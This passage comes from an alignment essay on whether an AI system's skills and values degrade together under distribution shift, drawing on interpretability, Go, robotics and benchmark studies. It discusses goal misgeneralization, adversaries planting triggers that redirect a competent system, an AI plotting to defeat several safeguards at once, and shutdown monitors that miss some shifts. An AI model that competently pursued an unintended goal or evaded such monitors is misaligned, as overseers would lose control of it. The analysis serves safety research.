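The heuristic view also needs a reason to think that skills are narrow. Hubinger and colleagues had argued the opposite. Some tasks require very complex behaviour, but training tends to favour simple solutions, and a network can stay simple by learning to search for good actions instead of storing the right action for each situation. A chess program that tries every sequence of moves takes only a few lines of code, while a list of the best move in every position would be too long to store.

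*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that the simplicity argument for search judges a program by its length and ignores its running time. A brute-force chess search takes only a few lines of code, but it would never finish choosing a first move. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, whereas gradient descent has to work within a fixed amount of computation. The essay's example is a network limited to 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation the network uses to compare candidate plans leaves less for producing a good answer directly, so training may produce a loose bundle of heuristics.

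In the essay, "search" means evaluating many candidates and returning the best. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses the word for any general method of solving problems. People search in Wentworth's sense but barely in the essay's, since they might directly consider a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. They are still general learners, so a network could also have general skills without inner search. The essay also grants that training might favour search where there are few shortcuts to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes.

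The budget has become less of a constraint since the essay appeared. It limits a single pass through a network, but a model that writes out its reasoning makes many passes and can compare plans in that text. It can also write and run a search program. An argument about what fits inside a single pass therefore doesn't show that such a model will be a bundle of narrow rules on a long task.

### From narrow rules to joint failure

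Put together, the premises give the following argument:

1. A trained network acts intelligently only through parts that were active in training.
2. Those parts are mostly narrow rules, because training has a fixed computing budget and doesn't favour a general search procedure.
3. The system's values are also computations that particular contexts activate.
4. Skills and values are equally local, so a shift that disables the values disables the skills as well.

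It follows that a system that has lost its values can't do anything clever with whatever behaviour remains.

The claim that skills and values are equally local is an assumption that nothing else in the list supports. Suppose, as a simplification, that every distribution shift can be measured on one scale. Let *s* be the size of shift at which the system's skills stop working, and *v* the size at which its values do. Skills and values fail together only if *s* and *v* are about equal. If *s* is smaller, the system becomes useless before it becomes bad. If *v* is smaller, any shift between the two leaves a competent system without its intended values, as the general-learner view predicts. A commenter on the conjecture made the same point, saying that the abstractions behind alignment might not hold up for as long as those behind important capabilities.

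The assumption has some merit, because the same training process shapes both skills and values, often on the same examples. It would be a little surprising if one kind of rule generalized much further than the other. But skills and values can get very different amounts of practice. A language model uses its language skills in every training example, but practises refusing harmful requests in only a small share of them. If wider practice makes a rule generalize further, *s* will usually be larger than *v*. A situation can also be new to the system as a whole but familiar to some of its parts. A possible example, from the post that proposed the conjecture, is an agent that fights for one army but defects to another in unfamiliar conditions and keeps its fighting skills.

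Developers could try to make competence and values fail together on purpose. Another commenter proposed a controlled shutdown whenever a system's inputs no longer resemble its training data. In the example, a factory robot chases a dropped part and opens the emergency exit. A separate program that has learned to compress pictures of the factory then stops the robot because it compresses images of daylight and open sky so badly. A critic answered that some dangerous changes would look familiar. If the factory installed a new machine with its own AI, the program might compress images of it well, even though the robot had never trained alongside another AI.

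### How language models do arithmetic

Researchers can partly check whether networks consist of narrow rules by looking inside them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) did this for simple arithmetic in four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The models received prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and had to answer immediately with a single token (the unit of text that a language model reads and writes).

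To find out which components mattered, the researchers ran a model on one problem but replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the right answer much less likely, they counted the component as important. Together, the important components formed a circuit that accounted for 96% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's performance. The circuit needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the middle and later layers.

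Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active in subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it made the model more likely to output a number in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to particular digits, or to problems in which both numbers were the same. No such rule can do arithmetic by itself, but a few together can narrow down the answer. Suppose one rule makes numbers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for numbers from 140 to 165, and a third for numbers that end in 8. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, fits all three.

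Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics of this sort. They then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems that the heuristic covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other problems. Some accuracy remained, partly because each problem relies on several heuristics at once.

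Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether a model first learns a proper algorithm and later replaces it with heuristics. They studied Pythia, whose developers had published copies from many stages of training. The heuristics built up gradually, and at every stage the researchers examined, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

This is good evidence that a useful skill can consist of many narrow rules. But it concerns quick answers to short problems, and the models are old by 2026 standards. The researchers also chose the categories of heuristic themselves, and they point out that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. Other researchers have found that small networks trained only on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, learn a real algorithm, so gradient descent evidently doesn't have to produce a bag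 of heuristics.

The heuristics also generalize more widely than one might expect. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but got it wrong in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction.

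Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how the model activates a shared circuit, since the circuit is the same across formats. The copying experiment is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the activity in those late layers may already contain the answer. But the overlap between formats suggests that a heuristic can survive a change of wording even when the process that should activate it goes wrong. This casts some doubt on the assumption that everything in a network is equally local. Researchers also still disagree about how language models do arithmetic, and rival accounts include symbolic pattern matching, parallel rough and precise calculations, and geometric representations of numbers.

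### Orbits, Go and learned planning

Arithmetic heuristics mostly give right answers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for a case in which a network predicts well without having learned the underlying principle. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' movements accurately. Then they trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. If the network had discovered Newton's law of gravitation, the search should have recovered that law. Instead it produced strange formulas that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had presumably learned rules for continuing orbits that were of little use for the closely related task of predicting forces.

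In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, although it played poorly by normal standards. Its best-known trick is to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help.

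Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on examples of the attack, trained it against a series of new attackers, and tried a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the original attack.

The Go results support the claim that skill can be narrower than it looks. KataGo had played an enormous number of games and still lacked a concept that an amateur can grasp in a minute. It also failed as the heuristic view predicts, by blundering rather than pursuing another goal. But these positions came from an opponent trained to find them, and ordinary opponents had not exposed the weakness. KataGo also uses a hand-written procedure to search through possible moves, so a system that plans can fail this way too if it evaluates the resulting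 positions badly.

Other game-playing networks have learned to plan without any such procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. With the program's usual search switched off, the network chooses a move in a single pass. In positions with one clearly best line of play, the researchers could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity tied to those future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move.

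In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues found something similar in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. The agent's network represents where the agent is going to push the boxes, and altering these representations changes what it does. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

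Even under the fixed-budget argument, we would expect search in Sokoban, because shortcuts are scarce. Chess has many useful shortcuts, so search in Leela is more surprising. But neither network shows general learning in the sense that matters here, since each plans within one game with fixed rules and may know nothing outside it. The studies do rule out the strong claim that gradient descent produces only direct rules from situation to action.

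### Success on new tasks in 2026

If AI systems relied only on narrow rules, they should do badly on tasks that their training didn't cover. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the software that ARC Prize uses to compare all models on equal terms. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness that lets it use the memory features its developer designed.

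Astra also used few actions. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With its developer's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems, even those that could finish the games.

When Astra could also run code, it built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled how the patrols moved, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. This closely resembles the self-correction that defenders of the general-learner view describe. It also limits the force of the argument about inner search, since a model that can write a route-finding program doesn't need one inside its network.

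The games are still small, and ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. It doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

Unsolved mathematics problems are new in a different way. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to select significant, difficult and unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the resulting test of 68 problems. A model has to prove or disprove a statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

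Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more. It solved one of the original two in all six attempts and the other in all four, so its success wasn't all luck. On most of the remaining problems, 172 attempts produced no solutions.

A 3% score is weak support for the heuristic view, because mathematicians had not solved these problems either. The format also adds to the difficulty. Epoch AI mentions an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to write out in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. The models Epoch had tested could not have memorized those solutions, because their published training cutoffs all came before the first solution appeared.

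These results are evidence against the claim that skills fail as soon as a task is new. They are much weaker evidence about values, because succeeding at a game or a proof only requires the model to pursue the goal it was given.

### How a defender could explain the results

Perhaps Astra has so many heuristics that some combination of them fits almost any task. People have developed techniques over many centuries, and a language model can learn a great many of them from human writing. New mathematics often applies a known technique to a new problem. Quanta Magazine reported on an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics no one had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

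This reply abandons most of what the view predicted. If the library is large enough to handle unfamiliar games and open problems, a system with rules instead of general methods may stay competent under large shifts. Something also has to select and combine the right rules for a new problem, and the better it does so, the more it resembles a general learner. To keep the view testable, a defender would need to say in advance which combinations the library cannot cover.

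The tasks may also have been less new than they seemed. Developers know what ARC's public games look like, and they could train a model on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize reports the best scores only on games that it doesn't publish. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on earlier versions of the test, explains that this reduces the risk of overfitting and of test tasks getting into the training data. Keeping the games private makes memorizing the answers much harder, but a model could still have practised on games of the same kind.

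The same reply works less well for the Erdős problems. Astra had surely trained on a lot of mathematics, including proofs in Lean, but it had no solutions to these problems to learn from. If general mathematical training counts as similar training, then human mathematicians also work only on familiar tasks.

A more promising reply is that the model learns the new task while working on it. A language model's parameters stay fixed during use, but it can pick up rules and facts from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The gap between Astra's two ARC scores fits this well. On the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. On the other harness, which also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best Standard score.

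GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed the same effect in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It solved all six levels of a game once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level. In both cases, a model's performance in an unfamiliar game depended heavily on how much it could retain of what it had just learned.

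A defender of the heuristic view can still say that the fixed parameters contain only heuristics, some of which are heuristics for learning. But the system's competence would then no longer depend on whether its training covered the situation, because it can explore, make mistakes and work out the rules. For its competence and values to keep failing together, its values would have to adapt just as well, but playing an unfamiliar game gives no feedback on honesty or kindness.

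## How a collection of heuristics can be competent at the wrong thing

In a 2020 forum essay, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that an agent that only follows rules can do the wrong thing skilfully if one of its rules applies in the wrong place. His argument challenges an assumption that people on both sides of this debate tend to make, that a system must be a general learner for its competence to outlast its alignment. The two sides disagree about whether AI systems will be general learners.

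### The switch-case agent

Barnett was responding to Hubinger and colleagues' focus on optimizers, systems that search for plans that score well on an internal objective. He had pointed out earlier that humans barely fit that definition, because they act mostly on habits and hunches, yet they can be dangerous. He preferred to talk about malign generalization, in which a system trained for one purpose causes something so bad that its developers would rather it had failed completely. Critics asked for a realistic example without search, and he wrote the 2020 essay in response.

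It begins with an agent that classifies its situation and runs the matching routine:

```
repeat forever:
    situation = classify(latest observation)
    if situation is 1: carry out routine 1
    if situation is 2: carry out routine 2
    ...
```

Programmers call a list of cases like this a switch statement, so Barnett named this kind of agent the switch-case agent. It never compares possible plans. It can be very good at whatever its routines do, but it depends on correct classification to run the right routine.

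His example uses Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which an agent fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down gently on a landing pad between two flags. Suppose that the pad is also painted red throughout training. The agent earns its reward for landing on the pad, but the colour identifies the pad just as reliably as the flags do, so the agent may learn rules about red ground. Barnett sketched three such rules:

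| Situation | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| Red ground to the left | 45% | 50% |
| Red ground to the right | 50% | 45% |
| Red ground directly below | 35% | 35% |

The stronger thruster pushes the craft towards the opposite side. When the red ground is directly below, both thrusters ease off and the craft sinks.

Now suppose the pads are blue and someone has painted a crater red. The lander steers to the crater and lands gently inside it. Barnett conceded that a soft landing in a crater is not catastrophic, and suggested imagining a vehicle that veers into the crater instead. The lander is hypothetical, but Langosco and colleagues later trained game-playing agents that failed in much the same way.

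The lander correctly located the red ground, but its designers didn't want it to go there. Barnett described it as mistaking the crater for a pad, though he warned that this language treats the lander too much like a person. An agent with a false belief might correct it as it learned more, but a better camera would only help this lander find the crater sooner. Defenders of the general-learner view say that learning more doesn't correct wrong goals, and here that is true of a machine with three rules.

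Barnett thought much more capable agents could have the same structure. One routine might prove theorems, another might compute the fastest route to Paris, and an outer loop would still choose between them by rule. Since the routines can be arbitrarily complex, he saw no fundamental barrier to such an agent becoming highly competent in the real world. If it misclassified its situation, it would run a very powerful routine at the wrong time.

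### What the replies established

Hubinger replied that Barnett had described an optimizer after all, one with a piecewise objective, meaning that the objective changes with the situation.

Barnett answered with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It is more natural to say that this person is following an instruction than that they are maximizing the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails. With enough ingenuity, one can describe any behaviour as maximizing something. One could even say that a calculator maximizes the probability of displaying whatever its program makes it display.

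Barnett's reply shows that an objective made up to fit an agent's behaviour explains very little about the agent. But Hubinger was also making a practical point about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. He thought developers could read a fixed piecewise objective fairly easily, because a switch statement is simple. Barnett worried that a tool built to find a single stored objective would fail on an agent like the lander, especially if the agent's rules were nested. Both could be right, since a tool built to find rules might still work on such an agent.

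Hubinger agreed that one can build simple examples like the lander. His more important objection was that a system needs optimization to be robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was quite uncertain about this.

A comparison from an earlier discussion of Barnett's ideas helps explain why. Suppose a prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. A prisoner who would walk through an open door but never plans an escape has about one chance in 100,000 of getting past all five. A prisoner who spends an hour a day plotting will look for a way to make all five fail at once. The lander is like the prisoner who never plans, so it would rarely get past several independent safeguards. But the plotter behaves like everyone else for the other 23 hours, so a system that searches only occasionally could be almost as dangerous as one that searches all the time.

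It therefore matters whether Barnett's more capable agents search. A reader asked him this in a comment thread headed *Computing the fastest route to Paris doesn’t involve search?*, and also asked why evolution had given humans the ability to search if bundles of heuristics would have worked equally well. The reader gave the example of an agent that cries when it is in pain, grins at attractive mates, and otherwise searches for whatever action will produce the most grandchildren. The two reflexes hardly stop this agent from being an optimizer.

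Barnett replied that the search was just a tool the outer loop used, and that the fault was in the loop. The reader had thought Barnett meant agents that never search at all, and withdrew the objection after this reply.

Barnett was right that the search need not be at fault. A route-finder can work perfectly and still send a traveller to Paris when the meeting is in Rome. But his case for high competence now depends on routines that search, so it doesn't show that narrow rules alone could make an agent highly capable. The lander example shows only that a bundle of rules can be competent at the wrong thing within its range of skills. An agent that could do this across many fields would need much more powerful routines, which would make it at least partly a general learner.

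In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah generally agreed with the essay that a powerful agent could follow heuristics instead of searching, but he reported that people with different intuitions had found the essay unconvincing. His agreement is an informed opinion and adds no new evidence. He had already called it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in Hubinger's strict sense, and said he still expected their capabilities to generalize even where their objectives did not.

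### Trigger and skill

Dividing each of the lander's heuristics into a trigger and a skill makes it possible to work out how the lander will fail without deciding whether it is an optimizer. The trigger is the condition that activates the heuristic, such as red ground to the left. The skill is the behaviour that follows, in this case a thruster setting that moves the craft left without letting it fall too fast. A distribution shift can break either part.

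Moving the red paint makes the rules trigger over a crater. The craft's weight and engines are the same as in training, so the skill still works, but it takes the lander to the wrong place.

Doubling gravity makes the lander worse at landing. Red ground still marks the pad, so the rules apply when they should. But the thruster settings are fixed and the craft now weighs twice as much, so it hits the ground too hard. If gravity doubles and red ground marks a crater instead of the pad, the lander crashes near the crater.

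The success rates below are invented to illustrate the pattern. The chance of a soft landing on the pad is the chance of heading for the right place multiplied by the chance of landing softly, assuming the two are independent.

| Shift | Heads for the real pad | Lands softly anywhere | Lands softly on the pad | Lands softly elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| Red paint moved | 5% | 95% | 5% | 90% |
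| Gravity doubled | 95% | 10% | 10% | Under 1% |
| Both | 5% | 10% | Under 1% | 10% |

A developer who counted only landings on the pad would see success fall from 90% to 5% when the paint moved and to 10% when gravity doubled. The two failures would look alike, but in the first the lander still flies very well. A developer who tested the two changes only in combination would see competence and alignment collapse together, which would look like joint degradation even though the failures had separate causes.

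In *CARL*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) trained agents to land under 100 gravity strengths drawn from a range centred on that of Mars, then tested them on other planets. The agents crashed more often where gravity was strong, but still made some successful landings on Earth and Neptune. They failed least often on Pluto, where gravity is weak, but fewer landings there scored as well as those on Mars and the Moon. Benjamins and colleagues think this was because the agents wasted fuel preparing for a harder landing. A trained skill can therefore degrade gradually, and a lander trained under varied gravity might do better than the 10% in the table.

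The difference between triggers and skills also matters for safeguards. One contributor to *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* suggested that a machine should keep predicting what its sensors will show next, and shut down if its total error grows unusually large. Such a monitor could catch doubled gravity, because the lander would fall faster than predicted. It might well miss the moved paint, because the lander would respond to its thrusters as predicted throughout its descent to the crater.

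### Robots that grasp the wrong thing

Some robots controlled by neural networks behave rather like the lander. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. If a certain scene always accompanies a certain task in training, the appearance of the scene can come to trigger that task, and the instruction may have little effect on what the robot does.

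*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) took a task in which a robot had to put salad dressing in a basket and replaced the instruction with meaningless letters. The robot made nearly the same movements as before. When the dressing was missing from the scene, the robot still reached for where it usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, and the models it tested still performed the original task.

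The robot that fetches the wrong object is more like the lander in the crater than the robot that grasps at air. The robot that grasps at air still makes the right movement but achieves nothing with it, so a skill can survive a shift without being useful for any goal, even a wrong one.

The skill can also degrade. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) trained robots on every object and every region of the workspace but left out certain combinations of the two. Success fell from 44% on familiar combinations to 0% on the missing ones. The robots could no longer reach the right object, and they became worse at picking up any object at all. This partly supports the heuristic view, because both abilities declined but choosing the right object declined much more.

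Instructions do have some influence. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaced four models' instructions with random sentences, and all four succeeded less often on the original tasks. For two of the models, replacing the noun in an instruction did the most damage on LIBERO-Goal, a set of tasks in which the same scene can go with several goals. We would expect this if training determines which cue becomes the trigger, because a model has to use the words when the scene doesn't reveal the task. Developers could presumably fix the lander similarly, by varying the pads' colours in training.

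### A language model built to fail this way

Language models can also stop using an ability they still have. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built small models with this weakness in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a model two ways of responding to multiple-choice questions, named Alice and Bob. Each question was labelled A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. After this training, the model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

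The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. It learned to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model still had the ability to answer them, but the label B now triggered a refusal.

Another version of the experiment comes closer to competence at the wrong thing than refusal does. In this version, Alice and Bob responded to the label they would otherwise have refused by choosing the letter after the correct one, which the model can do reliably only if it first works out the right answer. The result was broadly the same, in that training on either label worsened performance on the other.

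Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as simple and artificial. The experiments show that training can redirect a model's abilities without removing them, but they can't show how often this happens in models that nobody designed to fail.

### When skills break as often as triggers

The heuristic view depends on skills failing whenever triggers do. Suppose a system could meet 100 shifts, 60 that break its triggers and 40 that break its skills. At least 20 of them must break the triggers and leave the skills working. Triggers and skills can therefore fail together as a general rule only if shifts break skills at least as often as they break triggers.

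Equal numbers of failures aren't enough, though, because the same shifts have to break both the lander's triggers and its skills. If 50 shifts move the paint and the other 50 double gravity, the counts match but the triggers and skills never fail together. Christiano's argument that intelligent behaviour relies on parts that were active in training doesn't guarantee that they will, because the lander used its thruster rules on every training flight.

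Whether the condition holds depends partly on how many triggers share a skill. If an agent used one navigation routine for a hundred different errands, the routine would be trained in a hundred settings and each errand's trigger only in its own, so the routine would probably generalize better. The arithmetic experiments by Naganna and colleagues are consistent with this, since a set of neurons that served several formats could usually produce the right answer once it had the right activity. Reuse should therefore make failures of skill rarer, but each failure should affect every behavior that relies on the skill. Doubled gravity, for example, ruins all three of the lander's rules at once.

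When a task depends on a long chain of heuristics, capability and alignment seem more likely to degrade together. Suppose a distribution shift leaves each step with a 95% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing 20 is about 36% and of completing 50 about 8%. The system would then rarely finish any long project, including a harmful one.

However, this calculation assumes that the shift affects every step and that later steps can't repair earlier errors. Neither is true of the lander when the paint moves. Once it has turned towards the crater, the rest of the flight looks much like training, with red ground to one side and then directly below. If a gust blows the craft to the right, the red ground is now on its left and the first rule brings it back. Rules that respond to feedback can keep a system heading for the wrong target through many disturbances, without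 any search. A robot that repeats a memorized movement can't correct itself like this. Chains therefore lead to joint degradation much more reliably when a shift makes the whole task unfamiliar than when it changes only the cue that starts the task.

An adversary can choose which part of a system to break. Someone who wanted to destroy the lander would attack its skill, perhaps by jamming a thruster. A thief would paint a patch of ground red and rely on the lander's skill to deliver it there undamaged. The opponents that beat KataGo only needed it to blunder, so they had no reason to preserve its skill. An adversary who benefits from a system's competence will look for a trigger that redirects the system but leaves its competence intact. One such trigger is enough, so the system can be at risk even if most shifts would break both parts.

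Shah and colleagues extended goal misgeneralization to cover shifts caused by the agent's own actions. An agent usually needs working skills to change its surroundings much, since a crashed lander has little further effect on the moon. It is also more likely to change how things look or where they are than to change the physical laws its skills depend on. For example, the lander's exhaust might blow grey dust off red rock, creating red ground wherever it hovers. The rule for the final descent would then trigger far from any pad, and the lander would carry it out perfectly. Agents can also damage their own skills, such as by hovering until they run out of fuel. But on the whole, we should expect the shifts that agents cause to break triggers more often than skills.

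## What each view predicts and which tests can tell them apart

A developer has to sort a lander's runs under a distribution shift into three kinds: runs that achieve the intended goal, runs that competently achieve another goal, and incompetent runs. Otherwise, the developer can't tell a lander that flies skillfully into a crater from one that crashes.

Langosco and colleagues used similar categories for an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training but could be anywhere in testing. They counted a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin and reached the end. However, they measured capability failures on levels like those in training and goal misgeneralization on the changed levels. Comparing the two views requires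 all three counts from the same runs.

### Two shares instead of one success rate

Sorting the runs gives two quantities:

- The competent share is the fraction of all runs that competently achieve some goal, whether or not it is the intended one.
- The intended share is the fraction of those competent runs that achieve the intended goal.

Multiplying them gives the ordinary success rate. The views disagree about which one falls under distribution shift:

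| | Competent share | Intended share |
|---|---|---|
| **General-learner view** | Stays high | Falls |
| **Joint degradation** | Falls | Stays high |
| **Trigger-and-skill analysis** | Falls only if the shift breaks skills | Falls only if the shift breaks triggers |

Joint degradation predicts a high intended share because, on this view, values fail only where competence also fails. The runs that are still competent should therefore be the ones in which the values survived.

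Here is an example with invented numbers, in which two systems each make 1,000 runs under a shift:

| | Intended goal | Another goal | Incompetent | Competent share | Intended share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 50 | 850 | 100 | 90% | 6% |
| **System B** | 50 | 150 | 800 | 20% | 25% |

Both systems succeed 5% of the time, but they support opposite views. System A is still competent but mostly pursues a different goal, as the general-learner view predicts. System B has lost most of its competence, which is closer to joint degradation. The match is imperfect because three quarters of B's competent runs still pursue the wrong goal. A strict version of joint degradation would fit much better with 50 successes, 5 competent runs that pursue the wrong goal, and 945 incompetent runs.

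The intended share is also hard to measure when competence is rare. B's figure is based on 200 runs, but only ten competent runs would give almost no information about a system's goals. Those few runs may also come from the easiest situations, where the shift hardly mattered.

People who think alignment generalizes further than capabilities would also expect the competent share to fall and the intended share to hold steady. They disagree with defenders of joint degradation only about the failed runs, in which they think the system was still trying to do the right thing, and sorting runs by outcome can't show whether it was.

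### Deciding which runs count as competent

The counts depend on where researchers set the cutoffs. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization partly by low reward but never formally define "low". The definition by Friedl and colleagues sets a clear standard, but it requires the agent to pursue the wrong goal optimally, which few real systems would do. Experimenters therefore have to choose a cutoff, such as how gently the lander must touch down, and should do so before seeing the results.

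Langosco and colleagues also tried a way to recognize goal-directed behaviour without judging it by eye. They generated routes through a small grid and calculated how probable each route was under two assumptions. The first was that an agent was heading for some square, and they averaged over all the squares it might want to reach. The second was that the agent chose its moves by an arbitrary rule, and they averaged over many such rules. Comparing the two results gives the probability that the route came from a goal-directed agent.

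This probability was above 99.9% both for a route that reached the goal in a new place and for one that went to the goal's old place, so the method can detect competent pursuit of the wrong goal. It was only about 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The method works on a small grid because researchers can list every possible goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a sensible list of goals is hard to write.

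A run can also achieve the intended goal by accident. An agent that always runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it. If a system that ignored the intended goal would still reach it in 5% of runs, System A's 50 successes would be no evidence that A pursues that goal.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a goal

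Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair of a reward function R, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. Even a perfect record of behaviour shows an observer only π, from which they have to work out both p and R.

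For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner could ignore its reward function and always produce π. Observation alone therefore can't rule out any goal. Three accounts fit the lander in the crater equally well:

- The lander wants to reach red ground and flies there skilfully.
- It wants to reach the pad, but its planner mistakes red ground for a pad.
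- It wants to avoid red ground, but its planner always does the opposite of what would help.

Only on the first account does the landing count as competent pursuit of another goal.

One would hope to rule out the sillier accounts by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than π. One combines the planner that always produces π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward with a reward function that pays 1 for doing whatever π does. A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify exactly how the agent's biases work.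 (The argument for this last step is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture.)

Simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Suppose a planner p turns a reward function R into the policy π, and define a reversed planner −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so an agent with the opposite goal and the reversed planner behaves exactly like the original. Its description is barely longer, because it only adds two minus signs.

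These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is one letter long. They also depend on the observer knowing nothing about how the agent plans. People judge each other's aims fairly well, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they reason. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them.

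Researchers who infer goals from behaviour must therefore make assumptions about planning, and wrong assumptions could lead them to infer the wrong goals. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* notes that the usual methods assume people choose optimally or depart from it in simple ways, although human behaviour is much more complicated. Robots can pose the same problem. Suppose engineers program a robot to reach a charging station, but its planner considers only small changes to its current path. In an unfamiliar building, it gets stuck behind a wall. An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude that the robot's goal was to be behind the wall.

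*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on predicting an agent's actions. These limits also depend on the assumption that a model of the world guides the agent, which the heuristic view partly denies.

### Whether a heuristic-driven system has a goal to find

Someone might object that a bundle of heuristics doesn't divide into a planner and a goal, in which case two scales of robustness would be no better than one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives this some support. An observer can often work out what a dog believes about unattended food, because it is safe to assume that the dog wants to eat it. But with an AI system, the observer may be unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. Several accounts may predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which is true.

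*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises a different difficulty, because capability and choice of goal are not independent in the agents it studies. These agents set their own targets, and each must judge whether it can reach a target before pursuing it. That judgement is a capability, but a bad one can send the agent after the wrong target, so better judgement reduces both kinds of failure. The paper still treats the distinction as a sensible way to describe behaviour.

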